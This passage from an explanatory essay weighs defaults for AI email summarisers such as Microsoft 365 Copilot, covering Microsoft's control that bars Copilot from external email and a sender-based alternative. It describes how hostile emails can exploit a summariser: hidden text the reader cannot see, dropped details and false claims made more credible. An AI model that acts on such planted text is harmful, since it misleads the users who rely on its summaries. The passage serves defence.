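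Microsoft has built a control that would put this view into practice. Office 365 IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) explains that an administrator can bar Copilot from using any email from outside the organisation. In a test, Copilot could no longer find a message from Google about payments, although the message was still in the inbox. Microsoft confirms that the block covers summaries and is off unless an administrator turns it on. The control is still in preview, and Topedia's *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* says general release is due in February 2027. Google's controls are broader. A screenshot it published shows Gemini switched off for Gmail but on for Drive, Docs and Meet.

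The main objection to the block is that outside email is what people most want summarised. The furniture maker's forty messages come from a supplier, so a summariser limited to colleagues' mail would be useless for them. Office 365 IT Pros raises this objection and adds that the block applies to old messages, so the same question to Copilot may suddenly get a different answer. It also notes that the block treats sister companies with their own Microsoft 365 accounts as outsiders. The site suggests using an administrative unit to limit the block to likely targets such as executives, although Microsoft's documentation from April stated that its Copilot policies did not support administrative units.

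A second objection is that a plausible lie in visible text would deceive many readers even without a summary. This is true, so the case for switching summaries off rests on the harm that the summariser adds. It can pick up text that is hidden from the reader, leave out important details, and make a false claim seem more credible. Good extraction removes most of the hidden text, but the other two problems remain, and they matter more when the user reads the summary instead of the thread.

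A default that depends on the sender and the subject could suit the clerk better than either extreme. The product would summarise mail from colleagues and established correspondents automatically, and mail from a new address only on request. If a thread mentions a change of bank details, the product would show those messages above any summary. The sender rule would have helped with the supplier email, because its address, one letter off the real one, is new to the software even if it looks familiar to the clerk. It would not help if the attacker had broken into the supplier's real account. The email that Barracuda analysed might also pass as internal, because its "From" and "To" fields named the same mailbox. The software should therefore rely on the mail server's authentication checks, not on the displayed address.
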